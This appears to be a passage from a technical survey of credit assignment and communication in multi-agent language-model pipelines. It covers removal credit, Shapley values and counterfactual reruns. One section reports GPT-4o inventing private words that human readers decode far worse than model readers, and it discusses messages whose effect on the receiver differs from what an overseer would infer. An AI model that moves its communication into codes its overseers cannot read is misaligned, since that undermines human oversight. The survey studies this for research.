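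This complicates blame differently than an idle reviewer does. A reviewer that withholds approval from a wrong answer appears to be doing its job, and the error came from the planner or the executor. But withholding approval can also keep the team from receiving the hint that would have corrected the answer. Whether the reviewer was at fault depends on whether its role was to block wrong answers or to help the team find the right one.

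### Signals that acquire a meaning

The meaning of an agent's messages may be unclear even when its role is clear. Before language models, researchers studied this problem by training small neural networks to communicate from scratch. They usually used a referential game, in which a sender and a receiver see the same images, the sender describes one, and the receiver has to pick it out. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) traces this game to the philosopher David Lewis's work of 1969.

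In the experiments with untrained networks, the symbols had no meaning at the start. If the receiver happened to pick the right image after seeing a symbol, the reward made both networks more likely to repeat that pairing, and the symbol acquired a use. The pairings are arbitrary, since the networks would succeed equally well if both swapped the same two symbols throughout, much as in the recoding argument for one form of preference training.

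Language models begin with a shared language, so they have less need to invent one. Carmeli and colleagues tested how far prompts and length limits would move them away from it, using games with ten images. When GPT-4o had to describe an image in a single word, it invented words in 46% of descriptions for flags, 14% for photographs and 64% for arrangements of geometric shapes. It almost never did so when allowed two words. Qwen2-VL invented none even under the one-word limit.

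When asked for a concise new language, GPT-4o produced small dictionaries. In one, "snarp" meant a cylinder close to a small cube. Pairs using such a language identified 89% of flags from descriptions about ten characters long, compared with 79% for ordinary words at a similar length. Receivers that were not told about the new language did worse.

Fifteen people also played the receiver, without a dictionary:

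| Receiver for GPT-4o's flag descriptions | Ordinary language, five words | Invented language, one word |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Average of four models | 80% | 47% |

Random guessing would score 10%. GPT-4o was better than people at interpreting another copy's invented words, perhaps because both copies make similar associations. The descriptions also shrank from five words to one, so the lower scores do not measure the effect of invented words alone.

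These models followed prompts and their weights did not change during the game, so the results show that language models can use a private vocabulary, but not that joint training leads to one. In the published NeuroMAS examples, trained agents still wrote ordinary English. A penalty for every token would push a trained team towards shorter messages, and it would be worth checking whether the words in them keep their usual meanings.

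### Readable words and their effect on the receiver

A message has readable wording if a person understands its sentences. Its meaning for the receiver is what the receiver does differently because of it. A message with readable wording can have a different meaning for the receiver than a person would expect. Suppose a planner learns to write "Check the units" for every question about money, and the solver learns to respond by rounding to two decimal places. An engineer who reads the message will look for an error in the units, but the solver uses it as an instruction to round.

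Unfamiliar wording can be easier to check than this. If "snarp" always means a cylinder near a cube, a person with the dictionary can tell whether a description is right. Conversely, a solver can ignore a plan that is clear and correct. Reading the transcript can't establish whether the solver used the plan, because it doesn't show what the solver would have written after a different one.

Research on emergent communication has terms for part of this problem. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) explains that Lowe and colleagues distinguished positive signalling, where a message depends on what the sender knows, from positive listening, where the receiver's behavior depends on the message. When a sender signals accurately but the messages don't affect the receiver, a common measure of communication can still show that the messages contain information.

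### Do receivers use latent messages?

Zhang and Emu apply this distinction to latent messages, such as the key-value caches that some systems pass between models in place of text. They replace the message just before it reaches the receiver and keep everything else the same. They compare the real message with no message, with one the sender produced for another question, and with one the receiver produced for itself using the same amount of computation.

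From these comparisons and from the messages themselves, they obtain five measures:

- whether the message reveals if the sender's own answer is correct;
- whether having a message at all changes the receiver's predictions;
- whether the predictions change when the message comes from another question;
- whether the content for the current question improves accuracy;
- whether a separate sender is more useful than a message from the receiver itself.

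The accuracy comparisons fit together exactly. Let $U_0$ be the accuracy without a message, $U_{\text{other}}$ the accuracy with a message about another question, and $U_{\text{real}}$ the accuracy with the real one. Then

$$U_{\text{real}} - U_0 = (U_{\text{other}} - U_0) + (U_{\text{real}} - U_{\text{other}}).$$

The first term on the right is the effect that remains when the content belongs to the wrong question. The second is what the right content adds. Zhang and Emu tested LatentMAS, a system that passes on key-value caches, on the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH-500. The figures are percentage points:

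| Test and model | Overall effect | Message about another question | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |

On MATH-500, more than half of the gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The receiver may have benefited from the extra computation or from an example of mathematical reasoning, without learning anything about its own problem. The gain alone would therefore greatly overstate how much useful communication took place.

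In the first row, receiving a cache lowered accuracy and the cache's content raised it. The two effects almost cancelled, so adding the message pathway changed accuracy by only one point. A developer who saw only that change might make the opposite mistake and conclude that the sender was idle. For the larger model, both estimates changed sign, but the test used only 60 problems, so the sizes of those effects are uncertain.

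A message's content can also be useful even if the sender is not needed, as when the receiver does equally well with a message it produced itself. Zhang and Emu found that useful content and a useful sender did not always occur together.

The audit measures whether a message affected the receiver, but an engineer investigating a failure also needs to know whether the message was wrong. The engineer can at least compare a text message's claims with the question. To check a cache, the engineer would first have to recover claims from it that a person can check, then show that the receiver acted on those claims and not on something else in the cache.

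## Paying each component for its contribution

Zhang and Emu compared runs with and without a message to find out whether it helped. A trainer can use the same kind of comparison to reward each component for what it added, instead of giving it the whole team's score. Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, trained one team with separate rewards and with a shared reward, and the shared reward worked slightly better. This is surprising because researchers have recommended separate credit since the 1990s.

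### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed an early form of separate credit in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. Each agent receives the team's score minus the score the team would have had if that agent "had never existed". They called this the wonderful life utility, after the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Later papers call it a difference reward, which Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, write as

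$$D^a = r(s, \mathbf{u}) - r(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, c^a)).$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $\mathbf{u}$ the actions of all agents, $\mathbf{u}^{-a}$ the actions of all agents except $a$, and $c^a$ a default action that replaces agent $a$'s own. The second term doesn't depend on agent $a$'s action, so an action that raises $D^a$ raises the team's reward by the same amount. Subtracting this term can also remove much of the noise caused by the other agents' successes and mistakes.

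Removal credit applies this idea to a whole component. A component's credit is the team's score minus the score the team gets when a developer deletes that component or replaces it with a default. For a planner, the default could be a blank message or the message of an untrained planner, and the credit depends on which default the developer chooses.

The method of Foerster and colleagues, COMA, needs no default. It compares an agent's action with the average result of everything the agent might have done instead, weighted by how likely each action was:

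$$A^a(s, \mathbf{u}) = Q(s, \mathbf{u}) - \sum_{u'} \pi^a(u' \mid \tau^a)\, Q(s, (\mathbf{u}^{-a}, u')).$$

$Q$ is the expected future reward, $\tau^a$ is what agent $a$ has seen and done so far, and $\pi^a$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action. A separate network, the critic, estimates $Q$ during training. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on teams of units in the computer game StarCraft, where each unit saw only its surroundings. On average, COMA did better than the related methods they tried.

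Suppose the jointly trained planner from the invented table earlier writes shorthand 80% of the time and prose 20% of the time. With the trained solver, the pipeline succeeds in 90% of runs when the planner writes shorthand and 35% when it writes prose. The average success rate is 79%, so shorthand gets a credit of +11 points and prose gets −44.

Subtracting such an average does not change the direction of training. For any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the message the planner happened to write,

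$$\sum_m p_\phi(m \mid x)\, b\, \nabla_\phi \log p_\phi(m \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\phi \sum_m p_\phi(m \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\phi 1 = 0.$$

The expected update is therefore the same as under the shared reward, and only the noise differs.

COMA does not transfer directly to pipelines of language models. Its critic estimates a value for every action on a short list, but a planner can write far too many messages to list. COMA also holds the other agents' actions fixed, which works for StarCraft units because they act at the same time. A solver answers after reading the planner's message, so it has to answer again when the message changes. If its answer stayed fixed, no message could change the reward and the planner's credit would always be zero.

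### 115 points of credit for a gain of 50

In the earlier invented table, the team succeeded in 40% of runs with both components untrained, 30% with only the planner trained, 35% with only the solver trained and 90% with both trained. If each component's default is its untrained version, the planner's removal credit is $90 - 35 = 55$ points and the solver's is $90 - 30 = 60$. These add up to 115, although training both components raised success by only 50 points.

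Both numbers correctly measure the loss from reverting one component to its untrained version while keeping the other trained. Neither trained component works without the other, so each loss includes the whole 50-point gain, plus a little more because a mismatched pair does worse than the original untrained pair. A developer therefore can't add the two numbers to predict the loss from reverting both components.

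The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the gain so that the shares add up. It averages what a member adds over all the orders in which the team could form:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{o} \big[\, v(B_o + i) - v(B_o) \,\big].$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $o$ in which $n$ members can join. $B_o$ is the group that joined before member $i$, $B_o + i$ is that group with $i$ added, and $v$ is the score when only the members of a group are present. With two components there are two orders:

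| Order of adding the trained components | Planner adds | Solver adds |
|---|---|---|
| Planner first | −10 | +60 |
| Solver first | +55 | −5 |
| Average | 22.5 | 27.5 |

The shares add up to 50. The solver's 27.5 is a fair share of the joint gain, but it does not predict the effect of any change a developer could make. Installing the trained solver alone lowers success by 5 points, and removing it from the trained team lowers success by 60.

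When components duplicate each other's work, removal credit is too low. Suppose two search agents both find the fact needed to answer a question, and either agent would have been enough. Removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit. The Shapley value gives each half the credit.

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose Shapley values for teams of language models because equal contributors get equal shares, members who change nothing get nothing, and the shares add up to the team's score. The drawback is that ten agents form 1,024 subsets to test, whereas removal credit needs only the full team and the ten teams with one agent missing. They use Shapley values only for successful runs and propose locating the first error in failed ones. They have not yet tested either part.

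### A fair share can be a bad incentive

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, study a contributor who can choose among several ways of producing a result. They prove that no credit rule that meets three fairness conditions can always lead this contributor to choose the most valuable way. The rule must hand out exactly the value produced, give nothing to people who could not have contributed, and give each person the same credit for two results together as for the two added separately. The Shapley value meets all three conditions, so the proof applies to it.

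A hypothetical solver can either follow the planner's message or ignore it. If it follows the message, the team succeeds 90% of the time, but neither component could succeed alone, so the Shapley value gives each 45 points. If it ignores the message, it succeeds 60% of the time and gets all 60 points. A solver trained to maximize its Shapley value would therefore learn to ignore the planner, even though the team would succeed less often.

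Removal credit avoids this problem. Without the solver there is no answer, so the solver's removal credit is 90 points if it uses the message and 60 if it doesn't. The planner's removal credit is also 90 when the solver uses the message, so together they receive 180 points for 90 points of success. As with the shared reward, Holmström's theorem does not apply, because the credit a trainer assigns need not add up to what the team produced. The excess credit makes this method useless for dividing a bonus, but the method keeps each component's incentive in line with the team's.

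### The radiology team

Baba and colleagues train a team of four agents. One describes the left side of the chest, one the right side, and one the centre, including the heart and spine. The fourth, an integrating agent, reads their notes and writes the final report. All four start from MedGemma-4B, a medical model that reads images, but each has its own weights during training.

The shared reward adds three scores that compare the final report with a radiologist's. CheXbert checks 14 kinds of finding, such as pneumonia. RadGraph checks whether the report connects findings to the right parts of the body. ROUGE-L measures overlap in wording. For testing, Baba and colleagues also used GREEN, in which a language model grades clinical accuracy. GREEN was not part of the reward, so it is a more independent test.

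In the alternative version, each regional agent received removal credit. The integrating agent wrote a second report without that regional agent's notes, and the regional agent's reward was the difference between the two reports' scores. The integrating agent kept the full reward.

| Version | MIMIC-CXR: RadGraph | CheXbert | GREEN | IU X-ray: RadGraph | CheXbert | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
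| One untrained model | 0.209 | 0.523 | 0.388 | 0.265 | 0.469 | 0.653 |
| Untrained team | 0.106 | 0.309 | 0.344 | 0.141 | 0.348 | 0.649 |
| One trained model | 0.299 | 0.502 | 0.377 | 0.358 | 0.495 | 0.629 |
| Team, removal credit | 0.292 | 0.518 | 0.369 | 0.349 | 0.478 | 0.614 |
| Team, shared reward | 0.316 | 0.556 | 0.398 | 0.365 | 0.516 | 0.659 |

MIMIC-CXR and IU X-ray are collections of chest X-rays with reports, and the models were trained only on MIMIC-CXR. Removal credit did worse than the shared reward on all six scores. The differences are small, and the table gives no error ranges, but they matter for whether the team outperforms the single trained model. With removal credit, the team did worse than that model on five of the six scores.

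Baba and colleagues point out that the integrating agent normally receives notes from every region, so the second report's score depends partly on how well that agent handles the unfamiliar case of missing notes. This is a good reason not to treat removal credit as a measure of the regional agent's contribution, but a weaker explanation for the training result. As long as the other regional agents don't read the removed agent's notes, the second report doesn't depend on those notes. By the identity above, subtracting that report's score then can't push the agent in a wrong direction on average.

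However, it can add noise. The training algorithm, a relative of GRPO, already subtracts the average score of several runs on the same X-ray, which accounts for how hard the X-ray is. Subtracting the second report's score can then help only by removing variation caused by the other agents' notes, and the second report adds random variation of its own. Baba and colleagues conclude that, for short workflows with a fixed structure, a shared reward is sufficient and preferable to noisy removal credit. Their experiment supports this for one workflow in which each agent writes once.

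### A thinker that earns only what it adds

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, report more favourable results for removal credit. Their method, CCPO, trains a thinker that writes out reasoning and a solver that reads it and answers a mathematics problem. In each run $j$, the solver also answers the problem without the thinker's message, and the thinker's credit is

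$$\Delta^{(j)} = R^{(j)}_{\text{joint}} - R^{(j)}_{\text{solo}}.$$

Removing the solver would leave no answer, so Li and colleagues instead reward it with the mixture $g\,z_{\text{joint}} + (1-g)\,z_{\text{solo}}$, where $z_{\text{joint}}$ and $z_{\text{solo}}$ are the standardised rewards with and without the thinker. The weight $g$ is above one half if the thinker has helped on average and below one half if it has done harm.

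The table shows results on MATH500. The last column gives the CCPO-trained team's score after Li and colleagues removed its thinker.

| Model | Shared reward | CCPO | CCPO, thinker removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | – |

CCPO's lead is between 5 and 11 problems out of 500. Removing the thinker lowered all three scores that Li and colleagues report, so the solver was using the thinker's messages. But for two of the models, the solver trained with CCPO did slightly better alone than the whole team trained on the shared reward, so part of CCPO's gain may come from a better solver. Li and colleagues did not remove the thinker from the teams trained on the shared reward, so it is unclear whether CCPO made the thinker more useful.

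In tests with GRPO, CCPO scored higher than the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons and lower in five. With another training algorithm, it scored higher in seven, lower in five and the same in three. Each result comes from a single training run, and some tests are small. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, CCPO gained 15 percentage points with one model and lost 12.5 with another. CCPO also used extra computation to generate the solo answers.

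The formulas give another reason for caution. The solver writes its solo answer without seeing the thinker's message, so for a given problem, whether that answer is right has nothing to do with the message. Four invented runs on the same problem show what follows:

| Run | Team's answer | Solo answer | Shared reward minus average | Removal credit minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | +0.5 | 0 |
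| 2 | Right | Wrong | +0.5 | +1 |
| 3 | Wrong | Right | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | −0.5 | 0 |

The two solo answers differ only by luck, so removal credit doesn't show that the message in run 2 was needed and the one in run 1 was redundant. If the solo answers had come in the other order, run 1 would have received the credit. For a given problem, the solo answers don't indicate which of the thinker's messages were useful. Li and colleagues prove that removal credit can reduce noise compared with subtracting nothing, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average. Any real advantage more likely comes from the solver's new reward or from how CCPO rescales the credit.

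### A planner and its workers

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner that hands subtasks to workers. The workers can search the web or run Python code. All the agents use the same weights, in the main experiments those of Qwen3-8B, with different prompts. Agent $m$ receives

$$\bar{R}_m = 0.9\,R + 0.9\,C_m + 0.1\,T_m,$$

where $R$ is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, $C_m$ is the agent's own credit and $T_m$ measures whether its tool calls were valid. For a worker, $C_m$ is the change in $R$ when SHARP hides that worker's contribution. The paper calls this Shapley credit, but SHARP removes one worker at a time from the full team, so it is removal credit. Two workers that find the same fact would both get zero.

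The planner's credit includes a bonus that is a multiple of the average of its workers' positive credits. The planner gets this bonus if it would have failed without its workers, but not if it could have answered correctly without any of them, because their credits are then zero. It can therefore increase its credit by depending on its workers, even if the team doesn't answer more questions correctly. The argument that difference rewards avoid this problem does not apply here, because the planner's own actions affect the score that SHARP subtracts.

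SHARP still did better than MATPO, a planner-worker system trained on a shared reward, on all four main tests. SHARP scored 50.8% to MATPO's 47.0% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, 33.7% to 31.7% on GAIA-text, and 8.5% to 7.5% on WebWalkerQA. On FRAMES the two were almost equal, at 37.3% and 37.1%. Giving separate credit only to the planner raised the MuSiQue score to 47.6%, and giving it only to the workers raised it to 48.0%, so most of the gain appeared only when both received it. The MuSiQue test has 200 questions, so the full gain is seven or eight questions and the partial gains are one or two.

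The extra runs nearly doubled the training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. The trained system used fewer tokens per question, about 8,300 instead of 9,100. Over many questions, that saving might make up for the longer training. The comparison doesn't show how well a system trained with a shared reward would have performed given the same training time.

### Shared reward with small penalties

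A pipeline can also keep the shared reward and add penalties for faults that a program can detect. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, did this with MMOA-RAG, which answers questions using Wikipedia. A rewriter breaks the question into sub-questions, a fixed search program finds documents, a selector picks the useful ones and a generator writes the answer. The three trainable components share one set of weights.

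The components share a reward, the final answer's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The rewriter loses 0.5 if it writes more than four sub-questions, and the generator loses 0.5 if its answer is too long. The selector loses 1 if it lists a document twice or breaks the required format. Before joint training, Chen and colleagues trained each component on examples of its own task, so the components did not have to learn their roles from the shared reward.

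Joint training raised the F1 score from 44.7 to 48.3 on HotpotQA, from 43.0 to 46.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 46.7 to 48.6 on AmbigQA. Chen and colleagues then trained pipelines without one of the components. Leaving out the selector lowered F1 by only 0.35 points on HotpotQA, 0.21 on 2WikiMultihopQA and about one point on AmbigQA. Leaving out the rewriter lowered it by 1.2 to 1.4 points.

These differences measure how much the pipeline needs a selector at all, because the remaining components trained without one and could learn to do its job. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generator learned to ignore irrelevant documents by itself. If so, a later component again took over an earlier one's job, as the flexible counter did in the module networks. Removing the selector from the finished pipeline, which would measure its removal credit, could cause a larger loss if the generator had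 come to rely on it.

### Do higher scores mean better work?

MMOA-RAG penalizes a few features of each component's output, but it doesn't penalize the selector for choosing irrelevant documents. Chen and colleagues scored only the final answers. Li and colleagues did too, though they also tested their system without the thinker. These results can show that a component was useful, but not that its output was correct.

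*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the work itself. Its agents search a shared set of documents for pairs that contradict each other, and a program can mark every reported pair true or false. The team's output is all the pairs its members report, so the program can score any subset of the team without running the models again. Calculating exact Shapley values therefore takes little compute. Each agent receives mostly Shapley credit, plus a smaller share of the team's reward. Agents pass part of their Shapley credit on to members whose messages they cite.

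| Training of Qwen3.5-4B agents | Reported pairs that are true, 4 agents | Contradictions found, 4 agents | Reported pairs that are true, 8 agents | Contradictions found, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 6.2% | 33.9% | 13.0% |
| Shared reward | 15.3% | 8.3% | 16.0% | 13.7% |
| Shapley credit | 58.4% | 9.2% | 49.7% | 14.2% |

Training with either a shared reward or Shapley credit led the teams to find slightly more contradictions. The shared reward also led them to report many more false ones, while Shapley credit made their reports more reliable. This is the clearest evidence in these papers that giving each agent separate credit can improve work that people can check. But the task made the reports checkable before any training, and the results are for whole teams, so they don't show how reliable each agent became.

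The score itself also encouraged doubtful reports. He and colleagues trained on F1, which here equals $2h/(r+t)$ for $h$ true reports among $r$ reports when there are $t$ contradictions to find. A new report with probability $q$ of being true raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(h+q)}{r+1+t} > \frac{2h}{r+t}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad q > \frac{h}{r+t} = \frac{F_1}{2}.$$

The untrained team of four had an F1 of 10.5%, so a report needed only a 5% chance of being true to be worth adding. A developer who wants reliable reports would have to penalise false ones more heavily, however credit is divided within the team.

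Baba and colleagues also scored their agents' own notes, using a version of RadGraph that covers only statements about one side of the body. On MIMIC-CXR, the left agent scored 0.214 for the left side and 0.011 for the right, while the right agent scored 0.001 for the left and 0.257 for the right. Each agent kept to its own side, where its notes were about as accurate as the final report. If the report describes the left lung wrongly, an engineer can check whether the error was already in the left agent's notes. These agents trained on the shared reward, so they did not need separate credit to have readable roles. Their prompts had assigned the regions from the start. Baba and colleagues did not publish the same check for the team with removal credit.

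SHARP used removal credit itself to judge the workers, counting those with positive credit as useful and those with negative credit as harmful. Useful workers rose from 11.0% to 13.0% of calls, and harmful ones fell from 5.5% to 4.4%. The remaining calls, more than 80%, did not change whether the final answer was right. Some of those workers may have done their jobs well on questions the team would have answered correctly, or incorrectly, regardless.

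A worker can lose credit for correct work, as one of the paper's own examples of a harmful worker shows. The question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties did not yet exist, so the planner answered that there was no formal party. With the worker's report hidden, the planner guessed "Democratic-Republican", the benchmark's answer, so the worker's credit was −1. The worker's instructions were to return reliable facts and not to guess, and it was right that there were no formal parties in 1781. Training on this credit would make such a report less likely.

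## C3: replacing one message and running the rest again

In the Virginia example, the worker's credit depended on a single guess that the planner made without the worker's report. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a steadier comparison. Its method, C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation), compares a message with others the same agent might have written by finishing the run several times after each.

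### Four plans for buying pens

C3 starts with an ordinary run and records everything that the agents read and write. Each place where an agent writes a message is a decision point. To find out what a message was worth, C3 does the following:

1. It returns to the decision point by restoring the record up to there.
2. It samples $n$ alternative messages from the agent, all in response to the same input.
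3. It puts each alternative in place of the original message and lets the later agents finish the run, $c$ times for each alternative.
4. It compares each alternative's average reward with the average for the others.

If $\hat{Q}_j$ is the average reward after alternative $j$, its credit is

$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}_j - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{k \neq j} \hat{Q}_k.$$

In the earlier pens problem, the right answer was nine packs of 12. Suppose that the solver now usually follows the plan, and that C3 samples four plans and runs the solver four times on each:

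| Planner's message | Right answers | Success rate | Average of the others | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest number of packs that holds at least 100 pens. | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| Divide 100 by 12 and round up. | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 | +0.33 |
| Divide 100 by 12. | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
| Divide 100 by 12 and round to the nearest whole number. | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

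If the original run contained "Divide 100 by 12" and the solver happened to get the answer right, a shared reward would make the planner more likely to send that message again, while C3 would make it less likely because the planner's other messages lead to higher rewards.

Like C3, COMA compares an action with its alternatives, but it uses a trained critic to predict their value, while C3 runs the rest of the pipeline after each one. Optimas also ran the rest of a pipeline after two alternative outputs, but it used the results to train a local reward function, whereas C3 uses them directly as credit.

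Chen and colleagues prove that the credit is unbiased under a condition explained below. Averaged over many repetitions, it equals the message's true success rate minus the agent's average success rate at that point. A single estimate is still noisy. Its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\, n}{c\,(n-1)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward between runs that continue from the same message. For rewards of 0 or 1, $\sigma^2$ is at most 0.25, so with four alternatives and four runs each, the standard deviation of a credit can be as high as 0.29. The two middle credits in the table could therefore be largely luck.

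### What the record must contain

C3 is unbiased only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. Let $\tau$ be the record before the decision point, $S$ the complete state of the system at that point, and $F$ everything that follows, including the reward. For every message $a$ that C3 tests, the condition is

$$P\big(F \mid \mathrm{do}(m = a),\, \tau\big) = P\big(F \mid \mathrm{do}(m = a),\, S\big).$$

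The notation $\mathrm{do}(m = a)$ means that the experimenter sets the message to $a$ instead of letting the agent write it. When the condition holds, restoring the record works as well as restoring the whole system. Chen and colleagues then call the credit exact, meaning that its only error is random and shrinks with more runs.

A developer can meet the condition by recording and restoring every relevant variable, including the results and side effects of tool calls, the contents of any memory, and the choice of which agent acts next. The developer can instead resample random components. For example, if a search tool returns documents in random order, each rerun can draw a new order from the same distribution, which adds noise but no bias.

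The condition fails if there is hidden state, which is anything that affects the rest of the run but is neither recorded nor resampled. For example, if a later agent in the original run changed a customer's entry in a database, a rerun that restores only the messages would start with the changed entry. Chen and colleagues assume hidden state unless a developer can show that there is none. Their teams of agents for mathematics meet the condition because a program builds every prompt from the question, the earlier messages and fixed templates.

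Rerunning a language model from a complete text record doesn't restore exactly the same numerical state. Rounding errors depend on how the server groups its calculations, and they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on credit for single tokens in mathematics solutions. When the model reread the text, the estimated credit changed sign, or moved to or from zero, 14 to 28 percentage points more often than when Matteson repeated a replay from the model's saved internal state. The changes roughly averaged out, so they matter less for training than for an engineer who wants to single out one token. They disappeared when the server used calculations whose results do not depend on grouping.

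Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, found similar instability in coding agents. For each rerun, Gonuguntla built a fresh copy of the software environment, repeated the agent's earlier commands and let the same model continue. Even though the model always chose the most probable token, 90% to 96% of the reruns diverged from the original with one model and server set-up, and about half did with another. The divergence more likely came from the servers' arithmetic than from badly restored environments, because 99.99% of the repeated commands returned the same success or error code as before. Chen and colleagues, however, cite the study as a case of hidden state in the outside world.

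### The offset from deleting an agent

Removal credit also uses a rerun, but it deletes the message instead of replacing it. Later agents then read an input they would never see in a normal run. Chen and colleagues prove that this can shift every credit at a decision point by the same amount, and that more runs do not reduce the shift.

Suppose the pens solver succeeds 10% of the time without a plan. The four plans in the table then get removal credits of 0.90, 0.65, 0.15 and −0.10. If we instead subtract the planner's average success rate of 0.50, the plans get 0.50, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.50. Each removal credit is 0.40 higher, so "Divide 100 by 12" gets positive credit even though it is worse than the planner's usual message. More runs would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not remove it.

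Removal credit correctly measures whether a plan was better than no plan, but the offset biases it as a measure of whether the plan was better than the planner's other plans. In training, the offset leaves the order of the alternatives unchanged and, like the baselines described earlier, doesn't change the expected update. It matters more when a developer compares agents, because each decision point has its own offset.

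The proof gives only an upper limit for the offset, so Chen and colleagues measured it for the planner in a three-agent team on 150 problems. On 52 problems where the plan strongly influenced the answer and some plans worked better than others, the offsets averaged only +0.02, but their average size, ignoring the sign, was 0.20. Part of that 0.20 is probably noise from the small number of runs. In the half of the sample where the choice of plan had less influence on the answer, the average size was still 0.17.

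### How reliable the credits are

Chen and colleagues tested C3's credits with a planner and a solver that both ran on the small model Qwen3-4B, with its weights fixed. For each problem, C3 ranked four alternative plans using four runs of each. The researchers compared this ranking with a reference ranking based on 16 new runs of each plan. They used rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

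C3's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference. A second set of 16 runs had a correlation of 0.73 with the first, so C3 came close to the best agreement one could expect. A critic trained on C3's earlier runs reached only 0.29, and four times as much training data did not close the gap. The critic was a small text encoder, and a larger model might do better. Unlike C3, the critic can score a new message without reruns. The comparison covers 79 of the 100 test problems, because on the others at least one method rated all four plans equally.

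This test shows that C3's random error was modest. It could not have revealed hidden state, because the reference runs restored the same record. This limitation is not a problem for these mathematics teams, but it would be for agents that change files or databases.

Chen and colleagues also tested six teams with 2 to 10 decision points. They split the four runs for each alternative into two pairs, ranked the alternatives once with each pair, and compared the rankings. The table shows the results for the first message in each team. The third column gives the variance of the alternatives' true success rates, and the last gives the variance of the noise in an average of four runs.

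| Team | Agreement between the halves | Real differences | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents in a chain | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 3 agents in a chain | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 2 agents, 2 turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, 2 parallel solvers, integrator | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 5 agents in a chain | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 10 agents in a chain | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

In the ten-agent chain, the two halves barely agreed. The noise was about twice as high as in the two-agent chain, and the real differences between messages were about 25 times smaller. The first agent in the long chain only restates the problem, so the choice of restatement hardly affects the result. Based on the variances in the table, ranking the restatements as reliably as the two-agent team's plans would take roughly 50 times as many runs, but a developer would usually have little reason to do this.

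Assigning blame often requires comparing different steps, not alternatives at one step. Zhang (2026) studied this in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, using a single agent doing household chores in ALFWorld. Zhang used 27,520 reruns to make two independent estimates of how much each of 172 actions had mattered. The two sets of estimates had an ordinary correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of only 0.33. Within single runs, the median rank correlation was 0.60 where it could be calculated. Sixteen reruns per action were therefore often too few to rank the steps reliably.

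### Training results and cost

Chen and colleagues then trained the two-agent team with C3's credits and, separately, with MAGRPO and MAPPO. MAGRPO gives every message in a run the same score, relative to other runs on the same problem. MAPPO uses a learned critic. The first column of results comes from training and testing with a limit of 512 tokens per message, and the other columns come from a limit of 2,048.

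| Method | MATH500, short limit | MATH500, long limit | AMC23, long limit | Training tokens, long limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 88.5% | 75.8% | – |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% | 78.3% | 192 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0% | 76.9% | 214 million |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% | 81.1% | 120 million |

With the short limit of 512 tokens, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 points on MATH500, and the gain was consistent across five training runs. With the long limit, the lead shrank to half a point. Every trained team with the short limit scored below the untrained team with the long one, so much of C3's gain may have come from learning to fit solutions into 512 tokens. The long-limit results come from one training run per method, and the MAGRPO scores are from before its training collapsed.

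C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO because its reruns reused earlier messages. For each problem, it sampled two plans and four solutions to each plan, or 10 messages in total. The other methods used eight separate runs, which require 16 messages. C3 also compared the four solutions to each plan with one another, so it could assign credit to the solver from the same runs.

The number of new messages grows quickly in longer chains. Testing four alternatives, with four continuations of each, at all ten decision points of the ten-agent team would take 760 new messages per problem, compared with ten for an ordinary run. With a limit of eight alternatives per problem, a team with five or more decision points cannot test two at each.

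### Identical snapshots that replay differently

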